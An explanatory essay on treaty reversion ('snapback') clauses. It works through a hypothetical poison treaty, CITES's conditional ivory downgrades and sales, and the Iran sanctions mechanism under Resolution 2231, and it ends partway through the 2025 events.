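# Conditional downgrades with automatic reversion: loosening treaty controls only while safeguards hold

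## What is a conditional downgrade, and what does a reversion clause add?

A control schedule is a list, attached to a treaty or law, that assigns items to levels of restriction. The United Nations drug conventions have schedules of narcotics, the Chemical Weapons Convention has schedules of toxic chemicals and their ingredients, and CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, has appendices of plants and animals. A downgrade moves an item to a less restrictive level, or exempts it from some controls while it stays listed.

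Most downgrades last until someone gets enough votes to undo them. A conditional downgrade lasts only while stated conditions hold. If a condition fails, the earlier, stricter controls return, which is called reversion. Diplomats and journalists usually call it "snapback" when it is fast and hard to block. CITES has attached conditions to ivory sales, and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal attached them to relief from UN sanctions.

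Suppose that forty states have a treaty on farm poisons, with two lists. A poison on List A may cross a border only if both governments issue a permit for the shipment. A poison on List B needs only an entry in a public register. One rat poison has been on List A for years because thieves kept stealing it from warehouses and people died. Farmers want it, but the permits take months. The exporting countries have since built locked stores where inspectors count the stock, and the members are now willing to move the poison to List B.

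### Conditions before and after the loosening

The members could write two different conditions into that decision. Under the first, the poison would move to List B once inspectors had accounted for at least 99% of the stock for three years in a row. Under the second, it would stay there only while inspectors continued to account for at least 97% every year.

Lawyers have long had names for these two kinds of condition. The Louisiana State Legislature's *Suspensive and resolutory condition*, an article of the state's civil code, defines a condition as suspensive if nobody can enforce the obligation until an uncertain event occurs. A condition is resolutory if the obligation binds at once but ends when the event occurs. The three good years are a suspensive condition, and the resolutory condition is, strictly speaking, a count below 97%.

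The two figures differ on purpose. If members had to meet the same 99% threshold to get the downgrade and to keep it, a small drop from 99.1% one year to 98.9% the next would return the poison to List A, and traders would never know which list applied. Setting the threshold for restoring controls below the threshold for the downgrade leaves a threshold gap, which engineers call hysteresis. The drawback is that members tolerate somewhat worse performance after the downgrade than they demanded before it.

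A downgrade can rest on a suspensive condition alone, and proposals for AI treaties have so far concentrated on such conditions. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and calls a condition that allows the cap to rise a "relaxation condition". Finke also reviewed a group of arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specifies the criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early. Finke proposes raising the cap in stages, but does not propose a clause to lower it again if the safeguards behind an increase later fail.

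A reversion clause also differs from a fixed expiry date, which ends the lighter treatment on a known day however well the safeguards are working. Reversion ends it when a condition fails, which could happen at any time or never. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that drafts private law, makes this distinction in *Chapter 5* of its model contract rules, where a fixed date is a "term" and only an event that may or may not happen counts as a condition. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, a study of clauses that let somebody other than the UN Security Council end its resolutions, finds expiry dates more certain but far more rigid. Finke argues that if a limit on AI training lapsed on a fixed day, developers confident that nobody would renew it could spend the preceding months getting ready to expand.

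One text can contain both devices. Resolution 943 of 1994, which Galbraith cites, suspended some UN sanctions for 100 days once the co-chairmen of a committee on the former Yugoslavia had made the required certifications. The suspension could also end in five days if the Secretary-General made certain findings.

### The four parts of a clause

Any reversion clause has four parts: the condition, whoever monitors it, the trigger, and the controls that return.

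The condition can describe what people do (exporters keep the stores locked) or what results (inspectors can find 97% of the poison). UNIDROIT would call the first an obligation and only the second a true condition, because a party's own performance is something it has promised, not an uncertain event. Treaty negotiators need not follow contract lawyers here, but the distinction matters when something goes wrong and no one is at fault. If a flood sweeps away a warehouse, the exporter has broken no promise, but the poison is still missing. A clause meant to protect the public therefore has to depend on whether the poison is missing. Finke raises a problem about AI that applies generally, which is that the conditions that best capture the real danger tend to be hard to verify. Conditions that are easy to verify, such as a padlock on the door, tend to miss that danger.

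Someone must then do the checking. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, a paper on long-term plans that change as evidence comes in, treats this as a question of who should monitor what, when and for whom. In the example, the exporting country's agriculture ministry, inspectors employed by the treaty or the importing countries could do it, but their interests differ. The ministry would want the count to be above 97%, while a rival manufacturer of rat poison would want it to be lower and might even try to bring that about.

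Contract law addresses that last problem. Under UNIDROIT's rules, a party that brings about a condition in bad faith may not rely on it. In one of UNIDROIT's illustrations, an agent's contract will end if sales fall short of €1 million. The company finds a cheaper agent and withholds supplies so that the first one misses the target, but the contract stays in force because the company acted in bad faith. A treaty clause could adopt the same rule, but someone would have to decide whether a party had acted in bad faith, and the rule would not help if nobody identified the saboteur.

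The trigger is the fact, notice or decision that starts reversion. It gives monitoring results legal effect, and without it even excellent inspections would not restore the controls. Galbraith divides a trigger into three parts: the actor who may set it off (the "activator"), the standard that actor must apply, and the delay before it takes effect. A change in one part can offset a change in another. In Galbraith's example, a clause that gives the Secretary-General wide discretion and takes effect in a week might be about as likely to operate as one that requires two permanent members of the Security Council, a specific standard and a two-month wait. Other states would probably find the Secretary-General's version more legitimate.

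The clause also needs to specify which controls return, a detail drafters can easily neglect because "the old rules" sounds clear enough. It needs to say whether the poison goes back to List A for every exporter or only for the country whose stock went missing, and what happens to a ship already at sea. Under UNIDROIT's default rule, a resolutory condition takes effect only from the time it is met, so sales already made under List B would stay lawful. The members also have to decide how the poison could return to List B, and whether that would take another three years at 99%.

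### Three kinds of reversion

Suppose that the inspectors publish a count of 96%, and that decisions under the treaty need two-thirds of all forty members, or 27 votes.

Under discretionary reversion, controls return only if a body decides to restore them. Here, 27 members must vote to put the poison back on List A, and any 14 can prevent this by voting no or not attending. This is close to having no reversion clause, since the members could presumably always have voted to relist the poison. The clause adds an agreed ground for relisting and an agreed package of controls, which may shorten the argument, but the 14 members who have come to depend on the trade can still block the vote.

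In default-flip reversion, a notice starts the process, and controls then return unless a body votes to keep them loosened. For example, the rules might let any one member give notice once the count falls below 97%, with the poison returning to List A after thirty days unless 27 members vote to leave it on List B. The required majority is unchanged, but the same 14 members who could once protect the trade are now enough to end it. The Iran mechanism worked this way, with sanctions relief due to expire after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to continue it (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

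How much flipping the default matters depends on the voting rule. With a simple majority of 21, a blocking group needs 20 members whichever way the question is put, so the default determines the outcome only in close votes. With unanimity, it determines nearly every outcome, because one state can keep the default in place against the other 39. The Security Council is closer to the unanimity case, since each of its five permanent members has a veto. Galbraith uses the lawyer David Caron's term "reverse veto" for a permanent member's power to block the ending of a resolution as easily as it could have blocked its adoption.

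Under self-executing reversion, controls return as soon as a defined fact occurs, without a decision by any body. If the inspectors publish a count of 96%, for example, the poison goes back on List A. No member has to give notice, and no vote can stop it. UNIDROIT gives the example of a fund manager whose contract ends if the manager loses its licence. This kind of clause suits cases like that one, where an outside authority produces the fact and everyone can see whether it has happened. A government can still block reversion by refusing to let the inspectors into the warehouse, which prevents a count. A careful drafter would therefore have the clause treat a missing count as a failed one.

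A reversion clause can change who has to win the argument after things go wrong. Without one, or with a discretionary one, those who want the controls back must make the case for restoring them. Under a default-flip clause, those who want to keep trading must make the case for continuing. Under a self-executing clause, the members settle most of the argument before the count, when they choose the number that triggers reversion.

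### The arguments for and against

The main argument for reversion clauses is that they make loosening acceptable to parties that would otherwise refuse. A cautious member of the poisons treaty may think the locked stores will probably work, but still vote no if List B is effectively permanent. Galbraith makes this argument about the Security Council, where a state that can block a resolution at the start may be unable to end it later, and adds that such a state might also accept stronger terms in return for a way out. The argument is largely reasoning from incentives, supported by the Iran deal and by comparison with exit clauses in other treaties. A test would look for cases in which cautious states agreed because of the clause rather than because they had changed their minds about the risk.

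Supporters also expect the beneficiary to keep the safeguards up. Guards and inspectors cost money, and an exporter has less reason to pay for them once the poison is on List B for good than if a count of 96% would close the market. Galbraith similarly expects those who carry out a resolution to listen to anyone who can credibly threaten to end it, which gives the activator leverage. That leverage depends on the standard being flexible. A strict standard leaves the activator little to bargain with, and a self-executing clause leaves it nothing. Exporters may well prefer a self-executing clause, since no government can then extract unrelated favours by threatening to send a notice. The incentive to maintain safeguards is also weaker when many exporters share one count, because a careful country can lose its market through a neighbour's carelessness and may conclude that its own guards are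 a waste of money.

However, reversion makes the lighter treatment less valuable while it lasts. A company will hesitate to build a factory that depends on a listing that could end in thirty days. The notice period can also cause harm. Galbraith imagines a resolution authorising force that ends sixty days after someone activates the trigger, and points out that the states using force might sharply escalate to finish in time. Similarly, poison exporters given thirty days' warning would presumably ship all their stock before the controls returned, roughly the opposite of what the members wanted.

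States may also dispute whether a breach has happened and who may complain of it. Galbraith argues that where a clause relies on a state's belief that another has failed to perform, the others could refuse to restore controls if that belief was plainly not held in good faith. In 2020, governments disagreed about whether the United States still had standing to use the Iran clause, as the Center on Global Energy Policy (2020) reported. A dispute like that can leave some states applying the strict rules and others the loose ones. The prospect of such a dispute may also deter states from activating the clause, since they would bear much of the political damage. For this sort of reason, Galbraith thought states might rarely use discretion-based triggers. If nobody expects controls to be restored, the threat of restoring them would give states little reason to maintain the safeguards.

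The most serious objection is that reversion cannot undo some harm. Putting the poison back on List A stops the next shipment, but it does not recover what thieves took in the year of the bad count or bring back anyone who died of it. How much this matters depends on the item. If the danger comes from a continuing supply that people use up, restoring the controls removes most of it within a season or two. But if a single release is enough, because the item lasts or anyone who has it can copy it, the clause offers very little protection after the first failure, however quickly it operates.

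## How has CITES reopened trade under conditions, and can it close it again?

CITES sorts species into appendices. Appendix I lists species that trade threatens with extinction, and Humane World for Animals, a campaign group, says it more or less prevents commercial trade in them across borders. Appendix II lists species that trade might come to threaten. Dealers may sell these abroad only with a permit. The member states, which CITES calls parties, amend both lists by a two-thirds vote at a conference that meets every two or three years. Between conferences a smaller Standing Committee of parties takes decisions, and a permanent Secretariat carries out inspections.

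A listing usually covers a whole species, but the parties can split it, putting one country's population on Appendix I and its neighbour's on Appendix II. *Resolution Conf. 9.24 (Rev. CoP16)*, the 2013 version of CITES's rules for amending the lists, which the parties have since revised, discourages split listings because they make enforcement harder. A customs officer cannot tell from a tusk which side of a border the elephant lived on. The parties can also add an annotation, a footnote that limits which products traders may export, in what amounts and to whom. They have used both split listings and annotations for the African elephant since 1997.

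### The 1997 downgrade and the first sale

In 1989 the parties moved the African elephant from Appendix II to Appendix I, according to CITES's *Resolution Conf. 10.10 (Rev. CoP16)*. They moved every population, including some that were doing well. The parties acknowledged in a 1997 CITES resolution, *Consideration of proposals for the transfer of African elephant populations*, that elephants in certain countries may not have met the criteria for Appendix I when they were moved.

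At the 1997 conference in Harare, the parties moved the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe back to Appendix II because they thought those populations were not at risk of extinction, according to *Conservation and Sustainable Use of Wildlife* from Japan's Ministry of the Environment. The three countries could not export ivory until March 1999, eighteen months after the transfer took effect, and then only to Japan. *Elephants overview*, from IWMC, a group that favours wildlife trade, gives the maximum quantities as 25.3 tons for Botswana, 13.8 for Namibia and 20 for Zimbabwe.

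The parties attached nine suspensive conditions, or preconditions, which CITES's *Decision 10.1 Part A* (1999) lists in full. Among other things, the exporters had to fix the faults that a panel of experts had found in their controls, set up ways to put ivory revenue into elephant conservation, and withdraw their reservations (formal opt-outs) to the 1989 listing. The Secretariat had to verify compliance and the Standing Committee had to agree.

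The conditions had some practical effect. When Secretariat staff visited Botswana in November 1998, they learned that officials had apparently copied the store's older paper records into a database and destroyed the originals, and that a mishap had then wiped much of the database. Nobody could show where the tusks received before 30 October 1996 had come from. Namibia, by contrast, had police guarding its store round the clock and a computer record of every tusk. Botswana overhauled its system, and after another visit in February the Secretariat had only two remaining complaints, about instructions to field stations and an ownership certificate. According to CITES's *Verification of Compliance with the Precautionary Undertakings* (1999), the Committee's chairman cleared Botswana only after it had dealt with both.

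IWMC complained that the three exporters could lose their sales through no fault of their own, because of weak controls in Japan or a rise in poaching elsewhere. That is a fair description, but it is hard to see how a clause meant to protect other countries' elephants could avoid this.

Under one of the nine preconditions, lettered g), the Standing Committee had to agree before any sale on a mechanism to "halt trade and immediately retransfer" the populations to Appendix I. The mechanism would apply if anyone broke the conditions, or if poaching or illegal trade escalated because of the legal sale.

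The Committee got a much weaker mechanism. Under CITES's *Operational Procedure Regarding Implementation of Paragraph g) of Decision 10.1, Part A* (1999), the Secretariat would collect reports of poaching and illegal trade. If a country reported an important increase, the Secretariat would check whether the report was true and whether the increase was related to the sale. If it concluded that the sale was responsible, or that a party had broken the conditions, it would recommend that the Committee halt the trade. The Committee would then have to act, but it too would only make a recommendation. The version the Committee had accepted in 1998 covered only the three sellers and Japan, and the Secretariat pointed out that this ignored re-exports by anyone else.

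The procedure contained no steps for returning a population to Appendix I. Yet the British government, which then chaired the Committee, assured Parliament that there was an agreed mechanism for doing so if there was evidence of increased poaching or of a party's failure to comply (Hansard, 1999).

The Secretariat also had no baseline for poaching. It admitted in a footnote that information on poaching would become more precise once a new programme, Monitoring the Illegal Killing of Elephants (MIKE), could supply better background rates. The auctions took place in April 1999, the ivory reached Japan in July, and the buyers had their crates on 18 July. The three countries received about $5 million. If poaching had jumped that August, the Committee could not have stopped the sale because it was already complete.

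The trade stopped because the parties had authorised only one sale and it was finished, not because of condition g). That December, a British minister explained in Hansard (1999) that there could be no further trade unless the next conference agreed to a specific proposal. Earlier that year, the Mail & Guardian had suggested that calling the sale "experimental" implied more sales would follow if it went well.

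### From 60 tonnes to the 2008 sale

South Africa's elephants joined the others on Appendix II in 2000, without permission to sell ivory. A proposal to amend the listings, which CITES circulated that year, already invoked condition g). Namibia replied in a separate document that its sale had been completely isolated from illegal trade, and that new conditions would need more than "speculative assertions" about elephants elsewhere. MIKE had barely started work, so neither side could prove much.

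The 2002 conference agreed that Botswana could sell 20,000 kg, Namibia 10,000 kg and South Africa 30,000 kg in a second sale, once the Standing Committee was satisfied that certain conditions held. Two years later, SSN (2004), a coalition of campaign groups, noted that the committee was still not satisfied. The conditions were again delaying a sale.

By the 2007 conference in The Hague, the sellers wanted to add more ivory to the 60 tonnes. Kenya and Mali instead proposed, in CITES's *CoP14 Prop. 6* (2007), allowing the sale of the 60 tonnes and then banning all other ivory trade, except in hunting trophies, for twenty years. The parties compromised. The four countries could add government stocks registered by the end of January 2007 and sell everything together, but new ivory proposals for their elephant populations would then be barred for nine years.

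The Standing Committee eventually cleared about 108 tonnes of ivory for sale: 51 from South Africa, 44 from Botswana, 9 from Namibia and just under 4 from Zimbabwe. The auctions ran from 28 October to 6 November 2008, and Chinese and Japanese traders bought about 102 tonnes.

### Reading the annotation

The terms of that sale are still in the footnote to the elephant listing, now annotation A10. CITES (2025) reproduced the text after 31 African governments met in Botswana in 2024 and agreed to harmonise the annotation's rules on live elephants. The annotation first limits the downgrade to the "exclusive purpose" of allowing certain kinds of trade, including trade in hunting trophies, live animals, hides, hair, leather goods and two small categories of worked ivory (Zimbabwean carvings and Namibian ornaments called ekipas, set in jewellery).

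Raw ivory comes under paragraph g). Only registered, government-owned stocks that originated in the country qualify, so a government cannot sell seized tusks or tusks of unknown origin. In 1998 Botswana had set aside about ten tonnes of ivory that was foreign or of unknown origin. The Secretariat must first check the stocks and verify, in consultation with the Standing Committee, that each buying country has the laws and domestic controls to prevent re-export and manage its own ivory trade.

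The paragraph then sets the quantities at the 60 tonnes from 2002 plus the stocks registered by January 2007. The seller may make only one sale to each destination, under the Secretariat's supervision, and must spend the proceeds on elephant conservation and communities near the elephants. The Committee also had to agree that the conditions held before anyone sold the additional stocks.

The Committee can then end the trade partly or completely, on a proposal from the Secretariat, if an exporting or importing country does not comply or if there are "proven detrimental impacts" on other elephant populations.

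Reversion here is discretionary. The Secretariat may propose a halt and the Committee may agree, but if either does nothing, the trade continues. The power also does not allow them to return any population to Appendix I. The word "proven" sets a higher standard than the 1999 procedure, under which the Secretariat was to take a precautionary approach as soon as it saw reason for concern.

The annotation's strongest protection is probably that any elephant product it does not expressly permit gets Appendix I treatment, even though the population is on Appendix II. Once the countries had sold the permitted ivory, they could therefore not export the rest commercially, and nobody had to find a breach or win a vote to stop them. Anyone who wants to sell more must persuade two-thirds of the parties again. CITES can thus close the ivory trade quite reliably when it has opened it only for a fixed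 quantity.

The permissions for worked ivory have no such limit, so they better test whether CITES can withdraw a permission. In 2007, Kenya and Mali claimed that Namibia had not set up the certification system it had promised for ekipas, and that an uncontrolled trade had developed in ekipas that might be made from illegal ivory. They asked the conference to delete the permission. Both countries opposed the ivory trade generally, so their account may not be neutral. But the alleged failure of the safeguard did not suspend the permission, which is still in the annotation.

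### What the nine-year "moratorium" was

People often call the years after 2008 a nine-year moratorium on ivory sales, as does a paper that CITES circulated for its 2016 conference. The phrase can give the impression that the four countries had done something wrong and lost their trading rights for nine years.

CITES's *Decision-making mechanism for a process of trade in ivory* (2016) gives the actual wording, which barred new proposals to allow trade in ivory from populations already on Appendix II. It therefore restricted what the four countries could propose. Their permission to sell had already ended with the single sale. A country whose elephants were still on Appendix I could propose a downgrade and a sale the following year.

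The bar was not a penalty either, because the parties agreed to it in 2007, before the sale. The nine years ran from the sale whether or not anybody misbehaved, and no body had to find a breach. When the bar ended on 6 November 2017, the four countries got back only the right to make a proposal. In the terms UNIDROIT uses for contracts, the bar was a fixed term with no condition in it. The word "moratorium" is understandable, since these four countries had no prospect of a sale for nine years, but the bar was part of the agreement that allowed the 2008 sale.

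The parties also promised in 2007 to design a permanent procedure for deciding on ivory sales, which could have become a proper reversion clause. CITES's *Decision-making mechanism for authorizing ivory trade* (2016), which contains a background paper by the UN Environment Programme, suggested using data on poaching and seizures as conditions for trade and stopping trade if the countries no longer met them. The paper gave no thresholds and left open whether the conference, the Committee, the Secretariat or an outside body should judge compliance. The working group never reached agreement. Four African countries wanted to end the discussions, and the 2016 conference rejected the mechanism, as IFLScience's *Wildlife summit rejects attempt to resume ivory trade* reported.

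### The general rules for downgrades

CITES also has precautionary rules for other species leaving Appendix I, in Annex 4 of Resolution Conf. 9.24. A species must move to Appendix II before it can be removed from the appendices altogether, and it must stay there for at least two intervals between conferences, usually five or six years, while the parties monitor the effects of trade.

A species can move from Appendix I to Appendix II only if it no longer meets the biological criteria for Appendix I and one of several safeguards is met. The safeguard requirement is easiest to meet when there is little demand for trade in the species. If there is demand, the conference must be satisfied with the exporting countries' enforcement, or the proposal must include an export quota or some other special measure. A country with a reservation against the listing must agree to give it up, so that it cannot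 benefit from the downgrade while exempting itself from the system.

Annex 4 provides a way to reverse downgrades that rest on a quota or special measure. If a party or one of the scientific committees notices a breach, it informs the Secretariat, which tries to resolve it. If that fails, the Standing Committee may recommend that all parties suspend trade in CITES-listed species with the country concerned. It may also ask the Depositary Government (Switzerland, which looks after the treaty) to prepare a proposal to return the population to Appendix I, but that proposal still needs a two-thirds vote. Suspension seems a much more serious threat, because it can affect far more than the species involved in the breach and does not have to wait for a conference.

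Quotas can have a time limit. When it expires, the quota becomes zero until the parties set a new one, so the exporter loses its trade without anyone having to act.

Ranching provides another way onto Appendix II. Ranchers collect eggs or young animals from the wild, most of which would have died there, and raise them in captivity. Crocodiles are the usual example. Under a separate resolution, Conf. 11.16, a ranching programme has to benefit the wild population, and the country has to monitor that population, identify the products and send regular reports. If a country breaks these rules and the Committee cannot settle the matter with it, the Committee may ask the Depositary Government to propose returning the population to Appendix I, which leads to the same vote.

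### Has any population gone back?

No African elephant population has returned to Appendix I since the downgrades began, though opponents of the trade have repeatedly asked for it. In 2016 a coalition of 29 countries wanted all four southern African populations moved back, and Botswana, home to one of the four, supported them. Africa Geographic reported that the parties refused, and that they also rejected an attempt by ten countries in 2019. Another attempt failed in 2022.

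These were not really attempts to punish a breach. The 2022 proposal, CITES's *CoP19 Prop. 5* (2022), relied on a marked decline in the number of wild elephants. It more or less had to, because the criteria for Appendix I are biological. If a country kept very poor records of its ivory while its elephants flourished, the parties would have to ignore their own criteria to relist them. They had already acknowledged doing something like that in 1989.

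This also makes it hard to tell whether a breach has ever caused a population of another species to be returned to stricter controls. A government that wants to relist a population because of a breach still has to make a biological case, so the breach may not appear among the official reasons.

Relisting might not have closed the trade anyway. Under the treaty, a party can enter a reservation within 90 days of an amendment, and it then counts as a non-party for trade in that species. Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe had to give up their old reservations to sell ivory in 1999, but they could enter new ones if the parties moved their elephants back to Appendix I. They could then trade lawfully with any willing buyer that was also outside the rules.

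### Did the 2008 sale increase poaching?

The Committee can stop a sale over harm to other elephants only if somebody proves the harm, and the 2008 sale illustrates how hard that is.

Supporters hoped legal ivory would satisfy buyers and undercut poachers. Opponents feared it would revive demand, and Kenya and Mali argued that dealers would use legal stocks to launder poached ivory. Both effects can occur at once, so theory does not settle which is larger.

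The economists Solomon Hsiang and Nitin Sekar tried to measure the sale's effect in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, a 2016 working paper that the International Fund for Animal Welfare cites in *Elephant proposals and working documents*. They used MIKE's records of elephant carcasses, which go back several years before the sale. Rangers at each site record how many dead elephants they find and how many of them were killed by poachers. The second number divided by the first is the proportion of illegally killed elephants, or PIKE. Hsiang and Sekar looked for a sudden change in PIKE when CITES announced the sale.

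They found that their measure of poaching rose abruptly by about 66%, and estimated that smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71%. Neither natural deaths nor the other possible causes they examined showed a matching jump. They concluded that the sale had probably triggered the poaching crisis of the following years.

Fiona Underwood and Robert Burn, statisticians who had worked on the CITES elephant data, reanalysed the records and disputed that there had been a sudden jump. Part of the argument was about how to combine the sites. Suppose rangers at one site find two carcasses, both killed by poachers, while rangers at another find 200, of which poachers killed 60. The average of the two sites' PIKE values is 0.65. If you pool the carcasses, it is 0.31. Both figures are correct, but a few small sites can change the average of the site values a great deal from year to year. Hsiang and Sekar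 defended their result.

MIKE's continental figures do not establish whether the sale increased poaching. PIKE was already rising from about 2006, before the sale, and peaked in 2011. The earlier rise suggests another cause, though the sale could still have made poaching worse. PIKE is also an imperfect measure of poaching, because it can fall when a drought kills many elephants even if poachers kill as many as before.

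The pro-trade group IWMC offers another explanation in *CITES CoP18* (2021). It blames the nine-year bar for the increase in poaching and other illegal activity, and ties its argument to the supply of legal ivory. The dates do not rule this out, because the nine-year clock started with the 2008 sale, and a comparison of poaching before and after 2008 picks up the effects of both the sale and the bar. Campaign groups are equally sure that the sales were to blame. Humane World for Animals says the 2008 sale caused a poaching spike, and the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Lethal Experiment* makes a similar claim about the 1999 sale.

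Hsiang and Sekar's study is a reason to think the sale did some damage, and a cautious government would be entitled to vote against another sale because of it. But the study falls far short of proof that would satisfy a committee that includes sellers and buyers, and it appeared eight years after the traders had taken the ivory home. Kenya and Mali had warned in 2007 that nobody could establish with certainty why poaching had increased, and that MIKE could not provide early warning. They seem to have been right about both. A clause that stopped trade whenever poaching passed an agreed level would avoid arguments about cause, though it would sometimes stop sales that had done no harm.

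### The 2025 vote

Namibia tried again at the 2025 conference in Samarkand, Uzbekistan. Japan, China, Botswana and Tanzania supported its request to sell 46 tonnes of registered ivory, according to the Mail & Guardian. Smit reported in *CITES votes no to Namibia's ivory, rhino horn trade proposal* that supporters pointed to the growth of Namibia's elephant population from around 7,500 in 1995 to more than 25,600 in 2023.

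The proposal needed two-thirds of the vote and got 21.36%, according to IFAW. Committees vote first at these conferences, and the full meeting can reopen their decisions, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the full meeting changed only two of the listing decisions, both about plants. According to CITES, the African governments that met in 2024 had also agreed on a separate proposal to harmonise the annotation's conditions for trade in live elephants, and Botswana offered to submit it.

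Opponents of the trade have also failed to get the changes they sought. In 2019 the parties refused both to allow new ivory sales and to return the four populations to Appendix I. Changing the listing takes a two-thirds majority, so a little over a third of the votes can block a change. This helps those who want to prevent another sale, since the permission for the last one has run out. If the parties ever permitted sales with no limit on quantity and the safeguards then failed, the rule would help exporters just as much by making that permission hard to withdraw.

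## How does the Iran sanctions snapback work, and what happened when it was used?

CITES needs a two-thirds vote to withdraw a permission. In the UN Security Council, a single permanent member can veto a resolution to restore sanctions, and the Western governments that negotiated with Iran in 2015 had reason to fear that Russia or China would do so if the deal went wrong. The negotiators therefore chose default-flip reversion, in which sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them off.

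### The deal and the resolution

In July 2015 Iran agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In return for sanctions relief, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, check its compliance. The American ambassador told the UN Security Council that Iran would lose two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and 98% of its enriched uranium, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The deal also capped enrichment at 3.67%, a level suited to power stations, whereas a bomb needs about 90%. Iran complied at first, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran later went well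 beyond the limits.

The UN sanctions came from Security Council resolutions, so only the Council could lift them. It did so in Resolution 2231, which all fifteen members, including Russia and China, supported six days after the deal.

### From a notice to the old sanctions

Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, sanctions relief was first subject to a suspensive condition. The sanctions resolutions would end only when the IAEA reported that Iran had carried out a list of agreed steps. The IAEA reported this in January 2016. From then on, the relief was subject to a resolutory condition, meaning that it would end if a specified event occurred.

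Any participating state may notify the Council of an issue it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the JCPOA. The resolution does not define "significant" or require the IAEA or anyone else to confirm the breach first. In Galbraith's terms, the activator is any participating state, the standard is that state's own belief, and the delay is thirty days.

The Council named Iran among the participants, so Iran could give notice that another party had broken the deal. It would have no reason to, because the only result would be the return of sanctions on Iran. When the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran had no comparable way to punish it. Iran could only stop meeting its own commitments, and the resolution records its warning that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds for doing so.

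The Council must vote within thirty days of the notice on a draft resolution to continue the relief. If no member has submitted a draft after ten days, the Council's president (a post that rotates monthly) must submit one. This guarantees Iran's supporters a vote on keeping the relief. If the Council adopts no such resolution for any reason, including failure to hold a vote, the relief ends at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. The state that gave notice can stop the process before then by telling the Council that the parties have resolved the issue.

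Once the relief ends, six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 apply again as they did before the deal. They are much stricter than the JCPOA, which expressly let Iran enrich uranium up to a limit. *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate*, an October 2026 statement from Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, points out that Resolution 1737 requires Iran to suspend all enrichment. Iran would therefore lose its permission to enrich even if its breach concerned something else. The resolutions also freeze the assets of listed people and companies and restrict trade in arms and in goods for Iran's nuclear and missile programmes.

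The returning sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts that companies doing business in Iran signed before the snapback, according to *UN Iran Sanctions at Risk of ‘Snapping Back’*, an explainer from the law firm Skadden (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025). However, the work under those contracts must be consistent with the JCPOA, Resolution 2231 and "the previous resolutions". Read literally, the last condition removes much of the protection, because a contract that the previous resolutions prohibited is not consistent with them. The Council also encouraged governments to reduce any unintended harm to firms that had traded lawfully, but it required no particular action.

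Finally, Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption day. The Council would then close the Iranian file, and the power to restore the old sanctions would end. Under paragraph 9, none of this would happen if the old sanctions had already returned. Because of the thirty-day wait, a government that wanted them back had to give notice by about the middle of September 2025.

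### How the veto changes sides

A Security Council resolution ordinarily needs nine of fifteen votes, with none of the five permanent members voting against it. If the Council had kept this procedure and Iran had broken the deal, Russia alone could have blocked a French proposal to reimpose sanctions, even if the other fourteen members had voted for it. Iran arguably has two friends with a veto, and either could have blocked the proposal.

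Under Resolution 2231, the Security Council votes on a draft to continue the sanctions relief, and the sanctions return if the draft fails. Supporters of the relief need nine votes, and France, the United Kingdom or the United States can veto the draft alone. Russia cannot preserve the relief with its veto, because blocking the draft would bring the sanctions back. Any seven of the fifteen members can also restore the sanctions without a veto by voting no or abstaining.

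Once the countdown has started, a government that opposes the sanctions cannot block their return, and it gains nothing by delaying the vote. Its best hope is to show that the notice was invalid and the countdown never started. Both attempts to use the mechanism turned into disputes over whether the notice was valid.

### The American attempt of 2020

On 20 August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal, the United States notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. A UN arms embargo on Iran was due to end that October, and the Council had just rejected a US proposal to extend it.

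The United States argued that it had standing (the right to make the complaint) because Resolution 2231 lists it as a participant and the Council had never amended the list. On this view, the right to give notice came from the resolution, so the United States kept that right even after it stopped taking part in the deal.

Thirteen of the fifteen Security Council members disagreed that the United States could trigger the snapback. Britain, France and Germany shared its worries about Iran's nuclear programme, but argued that it had stopped being a participant in the deal in May 2018 and so could not use a right reserved for participants. The title of the presidential memorandum withdrawing from the deal supported their argument, as it included the words "Ceasing U.S. Participation". Russia also cited a 1971 opinion of the International Court of Justice, which held that a party that disowns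 its obligations cannot keep the rights that go with them.

Indonesia's ambassador, who was president of the Council that month, declined to take the matter further because the members did not agree, and nobody put a draft resolution to a vote. If the American notice was valid, the sanctions should still have returned, because they do so when the Council does nothing. The United States announced on 19 September that they had returned. Hardly any other government accepted this, the Secretary-General did not revive the bodies that used to supervise the sanctions, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim the following February.

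The American reading was not absurd, but it would have let a country abandon a deal and still enforce it against the other side. The drafters seem to have assumed that every listed participant would stay in the deal. They could have avoided the problem by adding a sentence on what happens to a participant's rights when it leaves.

### Thirty days in 2025

Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal, and the end date was approaching in 2025. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June. Iran then stopped cooperating with the IAEA, which could no longer account for about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%.

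The three governments gave notice on 28 August. *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that they called Iran's violations "clear and deliberate", but offered to extend the October deadline if Iran resumed negotiations, met its inspection obligations and addressed their concerns about its enriched uranium. They wanted the talks to include the United States, which had just bombed Iran. The JCPOA did not require Iran to negotiate with the United States. Russia's ambassador later called the approach "clumsy blackmail".

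On 9 September, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an arrangement in Cairo with the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, on restarting cooperation. Neither side published the text, and the two men described it somewhat differently. The Europeans considered it insufficient because it set no timetable for access to the bombed sites (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*).

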